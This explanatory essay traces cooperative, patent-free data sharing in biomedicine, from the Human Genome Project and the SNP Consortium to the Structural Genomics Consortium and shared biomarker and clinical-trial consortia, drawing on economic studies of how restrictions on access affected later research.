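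The Human Genome Project, a publicly and charitably funded effort to read the three billion letters of human DNA, ran from 1990 to 2003. Its American funders at first gave laboratories six months to release their data. In February 1996 the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed to release new sequence data every day. By 2003 the standard was to publish any assembled stretch longer than 2,000 letters within 24 hours, and raw readings within a week, according to Genome Biology (2003).

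*The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018) traces the daily release of data to biologists who studied a worm. These biologists had shared unfinished data to catch errors and coordinate their work, and two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, brought the practice to the Human Genome Project. The daily release rule also addressed the fear that gene patents would hold back research.

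Michael Morgan of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, called this a grassroots movement that funders had not imposed (*New Paradigms in Industry*, 2003). But the funders' power mattered too. The Wellcome Trust and the US National Institutes of Health paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, and Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their own data policies to stay in the project. Laboratories that ignored the rule could expect their next grant applications to suffer for it.

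Scientists who released data daily risked seeing someone else publish the analysis first. By 2003 the rules let outsiders use the data for almost anything, but reserved the first large-scale analysis of a complete genome for the people who had sequenced it.

In 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter founded Celera, which planned to sequence the human genome within three years and sell access to the data. Celera planned to release data every three months. When the public project's scientists objected, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", as quoted in *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. The Wellcome Trust doubled its funding for sequencing at its own laboratory, and the public project moved up its schedule for a rough draft of the genome.

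### The SNP Consortium

Two people's DNA is about 99.9 percent the same, which leaves roughly three million differences. Many of these are single-letter differences called SNPs (single-nucleotide polymorphisms). At one place in the genome, for example, some people have an A where others have a C. If the C is more common among people with diabetes than among people without it, a gene nearby may contribute to the disease. SNPs may also help predict who will respond to a drug. To search the whole genome for such links, researchers need a map of SNPs spread across it.

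The public database held only about 4,000 SNPs in April 1999, according to Bioprocess Online (1999). Morgan recalled that Glaxo had estimated that a first map of its own, with 150,000 SNPs, would cost $250 million. Every large drug company would have needed much the same map.

Ten of them set up a non-profit consortium with the Wellcome Trust that month: AstraZeneca, Bayer, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Glaxo Wellcome, Hoechst Marion Roussel, Hoffmann-La Roche, Novartis, Pfizer, Searle and SmithKline Beecham. Each company committed $3 million over two years and the Wellcome Trust $14 million, for a budget of $44 million, according to a programme summary by The SNP Consortium (1999). The consortium aimed to find 300,000 SNPs and map at least 150,000 of them by April 2001. IBM, Motorola and Amersham Pharmacia Biotech joined later. Motorola wanted to make chips that could detect SNPs.

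The companies hired five academic centres to do all the laboratory work. Of the budget, $31.5 million went to finding SNPs and $6.9 million to mapping them. Three of the centres read the same pieces of DNA from 24 people of varied ancestry and looked for places where the letters differed. The contracts set quarterly targets, and the consortium could move work away from a centre that fell behind. Members could withdraw only if the project underperformed.

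Members and outsiders received the data at the same time. Merck, which was not a member, could use the map on the same terms as Pfizer, so a company could have saved $3 million by not joining and still had the same access.

That was a small saving compared with the risk of having no map. Suppose a public map was worth $50 million to a company. Paying $3 million to join made sense if joining raised the chance of getting the map by more than 6 percentage points, which was reasonable to expect with only ten companies involved. Members also had a say in the project's priorities and quality checks, which mattered because they expected to use the data in applications to drug regulators.

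Morgan also cited antitrust law as a reason to make the map public, since large companies that shared it only among themselves might face legal trouble in the United States. The companies may have exaggerated this risk, because the 1984 law on joint research protected ventures that kept their results private. But a court could still have objected to ten of the world's largest drug companies shutting out everyone else.

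### Filing for patents to prevent them

The consortium held each SNP back until it had been mapped, then released the data in batches, quarterly at first and monthly later, instead of daily as was the Bermuda practice. A SNP is much more useful once researchers know where it lies in the genome, and the consortium feared that other firms would map any unmapped SNPs it published and apply for patents.

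This left a gap in which another firm might discover the same SNP and patent it. Morgan said company executives did not want to tell their boards that they had paid for the data and now had to buy it back.

To protect SNPs during this gap, the consortium filed provisional patent applications, which establish a filing date without starting an examination. For example, it might find a SNP in March, apply in April and publish the mapped SNP in July. If a genomics firm found the same SNP in May and tried to patent it, the consortium could show it had been first.

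Provisional applications lapse after a year, so in 1999 the consortium planned to convert them into full applications, and then into "statutory invention registrations" once the SNPs were ready for release. These American registrations put an invention on the official record, where it could block later patents, but did not let the owner stop anyone from using it. The purpose was "solely to establish the dates of discovery", according to NHGRI's *Human Genome Project and SNP Consortium Announce Collaboration* (2000), and the consortium would not let any of the applications become patents. Its contracts bound the academic centres to the same policy.

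The arrangement made the map precompetitive and left companies to compete over its uses. A company that used the map to find a gene involved in asthma could keep the discovery secret and patent a drug based on it. Although the project wanted no patents, lawyers from every member, along with expensive outside lawyers, took a long time to agree on the policy.

By July 2000 the consortium had mapped 102,719 SNPs. It then worked with the Human Genome Project to find more, and by the end it had mapped and released 1.25 million, more than eight times its target. Morgan also gives a figure of close to 1.5 million. Using the lower figure, each mapped SNP cost about $35, compared with the $293 implied by the original target and budget.

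Cooperation among the companies explains only part of this saving. Mapping a SNP in the laboratory cost about $193, but a computer could place it much more cheaply by matching the letters around it to the public genome sequence. NHGRI attributed the consortium's faster pace to the rapid growth of that sequence. A company working alone could also have used the sequence, so Glaxo's $250 million estimate would probably have fallen. Still, ten separate maps would have repeated most of the work. The companies and the Wellcome Trust were pleased enough with the result to use the same model for the Structural Genomics Consortium, which publishes the shapes of proteins.

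### Can too many patents block research?

The legal scholars Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg had made the general case for this worry in a 1998 article, *Can Patents Deter Innovation?* They described an "anticommons", in which people use a resource too little because so many owners can each refuse permission. This is the opposite of the problem with a common pasture, which people tend to overuse because anyone may graze animals there.

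Suppose a new medical test would earn 100 and needs ten gene fragments, each with a different owner. If each owner asks for 12, the developer would owe 120 and would give up, so nobody would earn anything. All ten owners would be better off asking for 8. But each knows the test can't go ahead without its fragment, so each has a reason to hold out for more. The developer also has to find the owners and negotiate with each one. Universities, small firms and drug companies want different things from a licence, and owners tend to overrate their own patents. Some also ask for a share of any future product in return for use of a research tool.

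Patent owners and developers can bargain, since both would be better off with a deal than without one. Patents may also encourage firms to do the early research. Whether patents block more work than they encourage depends on how often bargaining fails.

### What happened to Celera's genes

Celera stopped sequencing in 2001, when it disclosed an incomplete draft of the genome. The draft included some genes that the public project had not yet sequenced, and Celera could control their use by contract until the public project reached them. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use it for non-commercial research but not redistribute it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and had to negotiate a licence for any product. These restrictions lasted two years at most, because the public project had sequenced all the genes in Celera's draft by 2003.

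Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, a study published in its final form in 2013, used this episode to measure how the restrictions affected later research. Of 27,882 known human genes, Celera had held 1,682. The economist first compared them with genes that the public project had sequenced in 2001:

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes (1,682) | Public genes (2,851) |
|---|---|---|
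| Average number of publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Genes with at least a tentative link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Genes with a well-established link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Genes used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

This comparison is unfair to Celera, because the public project had targeted some medically important genes. When Williams adjusted for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001, the gap in later publications shrank from 0.88 to 0.33 per gene. The gap in diagnostic tests fell from 2.3 to 1.4 percentage points.

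A second test followed the same genes over time. It estimated that a gene attracted 0.11 fewer publications a year while Celera controlled it, a large effect given that the average gene had 0.24. Research on a gene increased in the first year after it became public and stayed higher.

The third test, probably the most convincing, used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene did not predict which year it was sequenced. The two groups soon had similar numbers of publications each year. But by the end of the decade, scientists had still linked fewer of the later group to traits or diseases, perhaps because they never made up for the research lost during the extra year of restrictions.

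Williams estimated that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 percent. Some scientists may have worked on other genes instead, in which case the total loss was smaller. The study also doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera, whose competition may have sped up the public project.

Bargaining seems to have failed for fairly ordinary reasons. Companies usually negotiated licences after making a discovery, when they had already spent their money and were in a weak position. They also had to describe their idea to Celera, which developed its own tests and might copy it. One academic was unsure whether the contract allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students.

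### What happened to patented genes

*How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) examines gene patents themselves, matching the gene sequences in successful and unsuccessful American patent applications to later scientific research and commercial investment. The patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing them with other genes would have made patents seem to encourage research.

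They dealt with this in two ways. First, they compared genes in successful patent applications with genes in unsuccessful ones, since somebody had thought both worth trying to patent. Second, they used differences between patent examiners. Some examiners approve far more applications than others, so when two similar applications go to different examiners, luck partly decides which gene is patented. With both methods, they found that gene patents had, on average, no quantitatively important effect on later research or investment.

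The two studies may both be right, because a patent and Celera's contract restrict different things. A patent applicant has to describe the invention, and anyone can read a published application, so scientists can learn from a patented sequence. Many academics also do research without checking for patents. Celera's users had to accept its terms before they saw the data, and they could not share the data with others.

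The studies also made different comparisons. Williams compared restricted genes with genes whose sequences were free for anyone to use. Sampat and Williams compared genes in granted patent applications with genes in refused ones, and the sequences in both groups were usually public. If a general fear of patents discouraged work on all genes, it would affect both groups equally and the comparison would not show it. The 2019 results therefore count against the idea that a typical gene patent blocks research, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of many overlapping patents, which worried Heller and Eisenberg.

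The results may not apply to other industries either. SSTI, an American innovation-policy organisation, reports in a summary of Williams's later work that when courts cancelled patents, innovation then increased in computing, electronics and medical instruments, but hardly at all in drugs and chemicals.

For the SNP Consortium, this suggests that releasing the data probably did more for research than preventing the patents did. The companies also had a financial reason to prevent patents, since even a patent that doesn't slow research can mean expensive royalties. They were also willing to pay to get data sooner. Novartis, a consortium member, also bought access to Celera's data. Venter said customers like Novartis knew the data would be public within two years but "didn't want to wait for it".

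The legal threat later receded in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that DNA in its natural form cannot be patented, though DNA modified or made in a laboratory still can be. Isolated sequences remain patentable in the United Kingdom and the European Union, according to *Intellectual property issues for open science practices in genomic-related health research* (2024).

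## The Structural Genomics Consortium: research without patents, 2003–2026

Soon after the SNP Consortium finished its map of human genetic differences, some of its backers began funding another kind of public data, the shapes of proteins. Scientists at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) proposed pooling the work because drug companies were each working out protein structures separately, according to Donner's *A conversation with Aled Edwards* (2014), an interview with the new consortium's chief executive. The Wellcome Trust was helping to build a synchrotron, a machine that produces the intense X-rays this work needed, and wanted researchers to use it.

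The human body contains more than 20,000 different proteins, which are long chains that fold into particular shapes. Aspirin works by attaching to and blocking one that produces signals for pain and swelling. A protein's structure, the arrangement of its atoms, shows a chemist which parts of a molecule to change to make it bind to the protein more tightly. Without the structure, the chemist has to make many variants and test which work best. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *FAQ for Non-Scientists* says that a structure can speed up the discovery of a medicine by 18 months or more, and that determining a new structure can cost as much as a million dollars.

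### How the consortium works

GSK, the Wellcome Trust and Canadian public funders put in $95 million to start the Structural Genomics Consortium in 2003, with laboratories in Oxford and Toronto. Edwards had to deliver 350 new human protein structures by mid-2007, all from a list the funders provided. The scientists solved 465. They promised 650 more for the next period and had solved 692 by 2011.

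Each funder nominated proteins whose structures it wanted solved. The consortium kept the combined list confidential, because rivals would otherwise have learned from a company's nominations which diseases it was working on. When the consortium's scientists solved a structure, they placed it in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. The company that had nominated the protein got the structure no sooner than anyone else.

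The consortium also runs its laboratories more like a company than a university department. It hires scientists to work on its goals instead of bringing together professors who have their own. Edwards told Donner that people lose their jobs if the consortium misses its objectives.

Under the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Open Science Policy*, last reviewed in 2020, its scientists "may not file for patents or other registered intellectual property protections" on their results. The ban covers everything they do while they hold a post with the consortium or receive its money, including projects that someone else funds. A scientist who wants to join a project that conflicts with the policy needs the board's approval. If the board refuses, the scientist must give up either the project or the post. Collaborators may not restrict research use of a joint project's results.

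Everyone else may patent what they invent in their own work, even if it builds on the consortium's results. Pfizer can patent a molecule it designs from a published structure, and so can a company that has never funded the consortium.

The policy also requires the consortium to announce the general aims and expected results of each new project at the start. This allows less secrecy than the original list did, although the announcement need not name the company that asked for the work.

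Edwards's main practical argument for the ban is that it saves time. Universities usually negotiate over patents and sign a contract before they exchange materials, and the consortium can skip most of this because it has no rights to negotiate over. It can also work with several competing companies on the same project.

### From structures to chemical probes

A protein's structure shows where a molecule might bind, but not whether blocking the protein would help a patient. To find out, researchers need a chemical probe, a well-tested small molecule that blocks one protein in living cells. The consortium published its plan for open probes in 2009, and GSK agreed to help make them.

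The consortium usually requires a probe to act on its protein at a concentration below 100 nanomolar in a laboratory test, to be at least 30 times weaker against related proteins, and to reach its target inside cells at about 1,000 nanomolar. Selectivity matters because if a molecule that blocks two proteins kills cancer cells, researchers can't tell which protein the cells depended on. Researchers also like to have a control, a nearly identical molecule that does not bind to the protein. If the control kills the cells too, the probe was probably acting through something other than that protein.

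Developing probes requires much more help from drug companies than determining structures did, because the companies employ many of the best medicinal chemists. By June 2010, GSK, Pfizer and Novartis had each committed the equivalent of eight full-time staff to a group of probes, according to the Structural Genomics Consortium's *Setting up partnerships to discover drug targets* (2010). That month the consortium released a probe called UNC0638 and published the data before any journal article appeared. Other laboratories were soon using the probe, or planning to, in studies of leukaemia, HIV and cocaine addiction.

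A probe cost more than $2 million to make, Edwards said in 2014, "and after we make them, we simply give them away." In 2010, a structure cost the consortium about $150,000, including equipment. Probes are also much closer to a product than structures. A company can't sell a structure's atomic coordinates, but a molecule that blocks a disease protein inside cells is roughly where a drug project begins.

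### JQ1 and the patents around it

JQ1, the consortium's best-known probe, was a test of whether companies would still invest after such a molecule became public. Chemists in Jay Bradner's laboratory at the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute in Boston made it, working with the consortium's scientists in Oxford, and the two groups published it in 2010. It selectively blocks all four proteins in the BET family, which help to switch on genes, including some that cancer cells need to grow.

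The researchers published JQ1's chemical structure and sent samples to other laboratories. JQ1 breaks down too fast in the body to be a good medicine, so companies still had plenty of room to invent better drugs. Dana-Farber applied for patents on related compounds, and Tensha Therapeutics, which Bradner co-founded, developed one of them until Roche bought the company in 2016. GSK already had its own BET inhibitor, which it published at about the same time as JQ1.

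Knapp (2024), in *Expanding the Druggable Proteome*, asks whether the open release of probes limits commercialisation, and cites JQ1 alongside a count of 44 clinical studies. Stefan Knapp heads the consortium's Frankfurt laboratory and helped develop JQ1. The count is good evidence that an unpatented probe did not deter companies from working on the BET proteins. It is weaker evidence that JQ1 attracted them, since GSK was already working on these proteins and other companies might have followed GSK anyway. Many clinical studies also end without producing a medicine.

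### An attempt to open clinical trials

In 2010 the consortium proposed extending its work as far as the first trials that test whether a drug works in patients. More than 90 percent of projects on new protein targets failed at that stage, and companies often failed separately on the same protein. The consortium cited Aurora kinase, a protein involved in cell division, as an example. More than 60 organisations had patented early projects against it, eleven compounds had reached the first phase of human trials and four more had reached the second. The consortium estimated that this work had cost more than £200 million, and said that nobody outside the companies knew the results, apart from rumours.

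It wanted a charity to fund research on perhaps 40 new targets through to this kind of trial, without patents, and to publish everything. The saving could have been large, because dozens of other companies could have stopped similar work once a failure was published. But a molecule that works in patients is very valuable, so it is awkward to ask a company to give up the patent at that point.

As a more modest next step, the consortium was working with three hospitals by 2014 to test its probes on cells and tissue from patients. For example, researchers might add a probe to immune cells from someone with an inflammatory disease and see whether the cells become less active. Patients' cells should show more reliably whether a protein matters in the disease than the standard cell lines that laboratories grow for years.

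A Brazilian member of the consortium told Toledo, in *New initiative to accelerate preclinical drug assays* (2015), that the work would be open until researchers had found an active molecule and confirmed that its protein was worth targeting. After that, any group could invest in a product. The open research had therefore expanded from protein structures to evidence that blocking a protein might help, but it still did not include the medicine itself.

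### Target 2035

Edwards and Cheryl Arrowsmith, the chief scientist in Toronto, then helped start Target 2035, an effort to develop a probe for each of the roughly 20,000 human proteins, according to ASBMB's *Targeting 20,000 proteins by 2035*. The consortium and its partners have made just over 200 probes, and companies and universities have donated more than 140 more. Together these cover less than 2 percent of the proteins. At $2 million each, 20,000 probes would cost $40 billion, about a hundred times what the consortium raised in its first twenty years.

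The plan included compounds less selective than a full probe. EUbOPEN, a project funded by European public money and industry, aimed to make about 100 new probes and to collect less selective compounds for about 1,000 proteins, according to Surf Wiki's *Structural Genomics Consortium*. Researchers can still learn from such compounds by comparing several that block the same protein. If five of them have different side effects but all stop a cell from dividing, blocking that protein is probably the cause.

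The rest of the plan depends on machine learning. In 2021 Google DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold system could predict the structures of most soluble proteins about as accurately as experiments could determine them. AlphaFold was trained on the Protein Data Bank, which by then contained thousands of the consortium's structures. The companies that paid for those structures wanted them for drug design, and few people in 2003 would have expected the structures to help make much of the laboratory work unnecessary.

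No comparable archive exists for the small molecules that bind to proteins, and the consortium is now trying to build one. In one method, chemists attach a DNA tag to every molecule in a huge collection, mix the collection with a protein, wash away whatever doesn't stick and read the tags of what remains. In an example Knapp describes, scientists screened 114 billion compounds against a protein called DCAF1, trained a model on the results and used it to choose 33 molecules from a commercial catalogue. One bound weakly, at 11.5 micromolar, and chemists then improved its binding about 300-fold, to 38 nanomolar.

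This case was encouraging, but computational predictions have been much less successful elsewhere. The consortium's scientists help run CACHE, a competition in which teams predict molecules that will bind to a given protein. Selected teams can each submit 100 candidates, which the organisers buy and test (*CACHE Challenge #3*, 2026). In the first round, 23 teams proposed more than 2,000 molecules for part of a protein linked to Parkinson's disease. Fewer than 1 percent bound to it, and the best bound at 48 micromolar, hundreds of times too weakly for a probe. The organisers publish the failures as well as the successes, which is useful because models need examples of molecules that don't bind, and companies rarely publish them.

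The new data go into AIRCHECK, an open online platform. Outside laboratories can contribute without paying. A laboratory sends in a purified protein, the consortium screens it, and the laboratory gets any confirmed binding molecules in return for letting everyone see the data.

The Structural Genomics Consortium (2026) now describes its aim as tools for "most human proteins" by 2035, although in some other announcements it still promises a tool for every protein. The goal looks out of reach if the consortium has to make probes one at a time, so reaching it depends on how quickly the models improve. Even with better models, someone would have to make and test the suggested molecules. In June 2026 the consortium announced a partnership with a University of Toronto group whose robots and AI partly automate that work.

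### Why companies pay for what rivals get free

By November 2024 the consortium had raised more than €450 million since it began, according to Knapp. Donner, the consortium's own accounts and Manufacturing Chemist's *SGC provides funding of US$49m to support drug discovery* give these figures for particular rounds:

| Period | Amount | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| From 2003 | $95 million | GSK, the Wellcome Trust, Canadian public funders |
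| 2009–2010, for probes | More than $50 million, including in-kind support | Wellcome Trust, Ontario, Sweden, GSK, Pfizer, Novartis, universities |
| About 2011 | $48.9 million | Public and private funders, with Eli Lilly and Pfizer as new members |
| 2020–2025 | €5 million for each company's membership | Nine drug companies, alongside governments, the EU and charities |
| From 2026, for the LIGAND-AI project | More than €60 million, shared by 18 partners | European public funding and industry |

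For €5 million, a company could nominate proteins, work on joint probe projects, place its own scientists in the laboratories and help choose the board and scientific committees. Members therefore had more say over what the consortium studied. Because the results were public, a company that didn't pay could still use every structure, but it had to hope that someone else had nominated the protein it needed.

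Members probably also get a head start on their competitors. The consortium says that its funders get no advance knowledge of its results, which is easy to believe of a finished structure. But a company whose chemists spend two years helping to make a probe will know a lot about it before its competitors do.

Edwards told Donner that many companies had objected at first that their money would only help their competitors, and conceded, "Of course, there is some truth to this as well." He replied that a company could spend a dollar on its own research and get a dollar's worth, or spend it through the consortium and get ten dollars' worth or more, because other members, governments and collaborating universities also contributed. This is a good answer if the company wants most of what the consortium produces. If only a tenth of the results are useful to it, it gets about a dollar's worth for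 its dollar, and its rivals get the same results free. The right to nominate proteins matters partly because it increases the share of results that a company can use.

The argument also gives a company no reason to pay if the others would carry on without it. The SNP Consortium had the same weakness, but it needed its members for only two years, while the Structural Genomics Consortium has to persuade its members to pay again every four or five years.

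Some academics saw the consortium as a factory that took money from real science, or as a way of "doing industry's business with the public purse". Governments asked why they should fund work that companies found so useful, and companies asked why they should fund basic science. Edwards thought the consortium needed both public and company funding, because many academics would refuse to work with a project that only drug companies funded. Without the companies, he expected the scientists to slow down and pursue whatever fascinated them.

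### Evidence on quality and usefulness

The consortium commissioned an evaluation from RAND Europe, a research institute, and Canada's Institute on Governance. The evaluators used several methods, including interviews with people who funded or worked with the consortium. RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*, completed in 2014, describes the consortium as a viable model that appealed to investors. Funders considered its research reliable and easy to reproduce, and many saw it as a way to reduce the risk of entering new areas of science. A clear majority of interviewees welcomed open access.

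These answers help explain why funders stayed, but most came from people who had chosen to take part. A company that had considered joining and declined might have given a less favourable account. Interviews also cannot establish how many of the structures would have been solved by companies anyway.

The consortium's output is easier to measure. The evaluation counted 1,195 protein structures, 17 probes and similar compounds, and 98 antibodies by 2013, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. By 2024 the consortium had deposited more than 4,000 structures. Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009) report in *SGC* that it supplied about a fifth of the new kinds of structure in the Protein Data Bank in 2008. That is a large share for one organisation, but a count of structures, like a count of patents, doesn't show how useful they were.

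*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) provides better evidence on quality by testing whether competition to publish first makes scientists careless. Protein structures suit this test unusually well because the Protein Data Bank records objective measures of how well each one fits the experimental data. One measure is resolution, the smallest detail the X-rays could reveal.

The economists predicted how often others would cite a protein's structure from what scientists knew about the protein before starting, such as its type and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Scientists were 60 percent more likely to be in a race to solve the structures of proteins at the 90th percentile. They also finished those structures more than two months faster, and the quality was substantially lower, by about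 0.7 standard deviations.

Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of promising proteins were lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve. They looked at structural-genomics groups, which aim to solve a wide range of structures and care less about being first. Only about 20 percent of these groups' structures appeared in a journal, compared with more than 80 percent of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the lower quality, the groups' quality should have fallen just as much on promising proteins. It fell less, which suggests that racing caused much of the problem. In a separate survey experiment, researchers expected to work faster and do fewer checks when they believed that a project was competitive.

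Other scientists eventually redid many of the rushed structures and recovered most of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

Their comparison covers structural-genomics groups in general, so it doesn't measure the consortium's own quality. It also concerns competition for scientific credit rather than patents, and university laboratories that never file patents still want to publish first. The results therefore support the consortium's practice of paying scientists to solve the structures of a list of proteins more than its ban on patents. The consortium's production targets could also create pressure to hurry, although the funders chose the proteins, which made it harder to fill the quota with easy ones.

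It is less certain whether open tools change what other scientists study. Most research on human proteins concentrates on a few that were already popular before the human genome was sequenced. The consortium compared proteins in one family, the nuclear hormone receptors, and found that scientists published more about those with a good probe. This fits the consortium's argument that tools attract research, but chemists may also have made probes for the proteins that already looked most interesting.

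The largest gap in the evidence concerns medicines. The Structural Genomics Consortium (2024) counts more than 85 clinical trials and late-stage preclinical programmes based on ideas that came from its probes. Nobody has published a count of medicines that would not exist without the consortium, or a good estimate of how much sooner any medicine arrived because of it. A study could compare proteins that received an open probe with similar ones that did not, much as Williams compared genes that became public in different years. It would have to account for companies having nominated the proteins they already thought promising. Drugs also take more than ten years to develop, so the results for probes released after about 2015 would still be incomplete.

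### Who pays in 2026

Nine companies supported the consortium from 2020 to 2025: AbbVie, Bayer, Boehringer Ingelheim, Genentech, Janssen, Merck KGaA, Merck & Co (US), Pfizer and Takeda. The Structural Genomics Consortium's *Members & Technology Partners* (2026) lists six funding members. Only Janssen and Pfizer remain from the earlier nine, and the others are Amgen, AstraZeneca, Bristol Myers Squibb and Novo Nordisk. The page does not list GSK, which had the original idea for the consortium, and no longer names the Wellcome Trust as a funder.

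Some companies may have left satisfied, with the structures and probes they wanted, and AI predictions have made new structures less of a reason to join. But the consortium can do little to keep a company that loses interest, because former members keep the same access to the results.

The charity at the centre of the consortium has had uneven income. It received nothing in the year to June 2023, £14,000 the following year and £4.7 million in the year to June 2025, according to Open Charities' *Structural Genomics Consortium*. It kept spending, and its assets fell from £10.3 million in 2022 to £3.5 million in 2025. The drop in income doesn't mean research stopped, because the accounts leave out much of the money that goes directly to the university laboratories. Income may also have been uneven because companies paid for several years at once.

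The largest new project is LIGAND-AI, which Pfizer and the consortium launched in January 2026 to produce open data on which molecules bind to thousands of proteins. New laboratories joined at the University of Melbourne in September and the University of Leicester in November. Oxford, one of the two original sites, is no longer on the consortium's list of laboratories.

Amgen, Bristol Myers Squibb and Janssen still fund the consortium directly. Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Novo Nordisk contribute through LIGAND-AI, which runs for five years, so the consortium will need new commitments from half of its company funders by about the end of 2030.

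## Shared clinical trial data, biomarkers and standards, 2004–2026

Drug companies keep unpatented molecules secret from rivals but often share the tests they use to evaluate them. Many of these tests measure a biomarker, a sign of what is happening in the body, such as a protein that appears in urine when the kidneys are injured.

A company can use any biomarker in its own research, but regulators have to trust the biomarker before it can serve as evidence that a drug is safe or works. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency can "qualify" a biomarker, usually for a stated purpose that covers any company's drugs. A company that paid for all the evidence would therefore be funding a tool its rivals could use too. It would also struggle to collect enough evidence alone, because regulators want to know whether the biomarker works with many kinds of drug.

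*Biomarkers in Medicines Development* counts 77 biomarker procedures at the European agency from 2008 to 2020, of which only nine ended in qualification. Bristol-Myers Squibb obtained three of the nine by itself, all for trials of a single Alzheimer's drug. Those three were among 20 requests that companies made for particular drug programmes. The other 57 requests produced six qualifications, a slightly lower success rate. The numbers are small and many requests sought only advice, but they don't suggest that regulators accept biomarkers only from consortia. A better argument for pooling is that a marker qualified for one drug's trials is of little use to anyone else.

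### Testing one another's kidney markers

The Critical Path Institute, an American non-profit, runs the Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, in which drug companies check whether one another's safety tests work. Its best-known work concerns the kidney. Drugs contribute to 19 to 25 percent of cases of acute kidney failure, according to *Evaluation of biomarkers for in vitro prediction of drug-induced nephrotoxicity*. Doctors usually look for kidney damage by measuring two waste products in the blood, creatinine and urea nitrogen, which build up when the kidneys filter poorly. These levels correlate poorly with the actual injury and don't show which part of the kidney is hurt.

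A protein that injured kidney cells release into the urine could give an earlier and more precise warning. To check such a marker, researchers give rats a substance known to harm the kidneys, measure the protein in the urine and then examine the kidney tissue under a microscope. A good marker rises in the animals with damaged tissue and stays low in the rest. One laboratory might get this result because of how it handles samples, or because it happened to choose a substance that suits the marker, so the evidence is much stronger when several companies repeat the test with different substances. The companies can use old drugs with well-known side effects, without revealing anything about the drugs they hope to sell.

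*Food and drug administration's critical path initiative and innovations in drug development* reports that American and European regulators accepted seven urine markers in May 2008. Both agencies had advised the consortium during the work, so the companies had some idea of what evidence the agencies would accept. A second group, the Health and Environmental Sciences Institute, won qualification for further markers in 2010. The institute's own account, *ILSI Health and Environmental Sciences Institute (HESI)*, reports that these have become routine across the industry. The institute also compared laboratory tests for drugs that disturb the heart's rhythm, and regulators used the results when writing an international guideline.

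Pooling data got the kidney injury markers accepted, but the process was slow. The 2008 decision covered only laboratory research. The FDA did not accept a panel of six markers for use in healthy volunteers, who take part in the first human trials of a drug, until 2018. *The Current State of the Art in Acute Kidney Injury* still describes their use in later trials, with patients, as a hope.

### The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative

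Alzheimer's disease is harder to measure than kidney damage. It develops over many years, and companies running trials could once judge it only by symptoms and scores on memory and thinking tests. The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) began in 2004 to find better measures. It uses brain scans and laboratory tests to follow volunteers, some healthy and some with memory problems.

The US National Institute on Aging, 13 drug companies and two foundations pooled money and expertise in the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI). Its founders planned it for five years, but renewals extended it to 2021, by which time it had more than 30 partners and a total budget of over $150 million, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*. Researchers anywhere can apply to use the data, and the companies that funded ADNI got no early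 access.

The companies benefited mainly when designing trials. Suppose a trial needs 200 participants whose memory would get worse during the study without treatment. If only one in five volunteers would decline, the company has to recruit 1,000 people. If a scan can identify a group in which two in five would decline, it has to recruit only 500. European regulators have qualified one such sign, a small hippocampus (a part of the brain involved in memory), for choosing participants in trials on early Alzheimer's disease. Every company testing an Alzheimer's drug has the same recruitment problem, and solving it doesn't show which drug will work.

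Scientists have also used the data for purposes far from the original one. *Biological Versus Technical Reliability of Epigenetic Clocks and Implications for Disease Prognosis* (2026), for example, is about tests that estimate a person's biological age from chemical marks on their DNA. Its funding note lists the National Institute on Aging as the current funder of ADNI's data collection and company contributions as past support. The past contributors include GE Healthcare, which makes scanners, and Fujirebio, which makes laboratory tests. These suppliers had a more direct reason to pay than the drug companies did, since they gain customers when a measure that relies on their products becomes standard in trials.

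### The Accelerating Medicines Partnership

ADNI helped inspire the Accelerating Medicines Partnership, according to *Data sharing as the foundation of discovery*. The US National Institutes of Health, the FDA, drug companies and non-profits launched the partnership in 2014. The Foundation for the National Institutes of Health, a charity that had also collected the companies' money for ADNI, manages it.

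*AD Informer Set* describes the two parts of the Alzheimer's programme. One added brain scans for tau, a protein that forms tangles in the disease, to two trials of preventive drugs, to see whether the scans could track the disease or a patient's response to treatment. The other went beyond measurement and looked for new drug targets, the proteins or processes that a medicine might act on. A company that is first to learn of a good target can start a drug project before its rivals, so it gives up more of an advantage by sharing a target than by sharing a scan. But it can still keep the drug to itself, much as companies did with drugs they developed from the published protein structures.

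A five-year programme for Parkinson's disease followed in 2018. Its funders included GSK, Pfizer, Sanofi and the Michael J. Fox Foundation, according to *PDualNet*. Much of the work was putting data from eight groups of patients into a common format so that researchers could analyse them together. *Advancing precision medicine therapeutics for Parkinson's* reports that scientists around the world are using the data and have published several papers.

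### What companies share from their trials

Large drug companies set up the non-profit TransCelerate in 2012 to make trials easier to run. It publishes a common template for trial protocols, the documents that set out whom a trial will enrol and what doctors will measure. A hospital that works on trials for five companies can then find the same information in the same place in each protocol. Companies can share the template without disclosing their trial plans, because each fills in its own copy.

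TransCelerate has also pooled records of past trials, for instance to work out how many participants usually drop out and what dropout rate should worry a trial's managers. *Historical Benchmarks for Quality Tolerance Limits Parameters in Clinical Trials* describes the procedure. Companies removed the names of their trials and sent the figures to an independent consultant acting as an honest broker. The consultant balanced the data so that no company's trials would dominate the averages.

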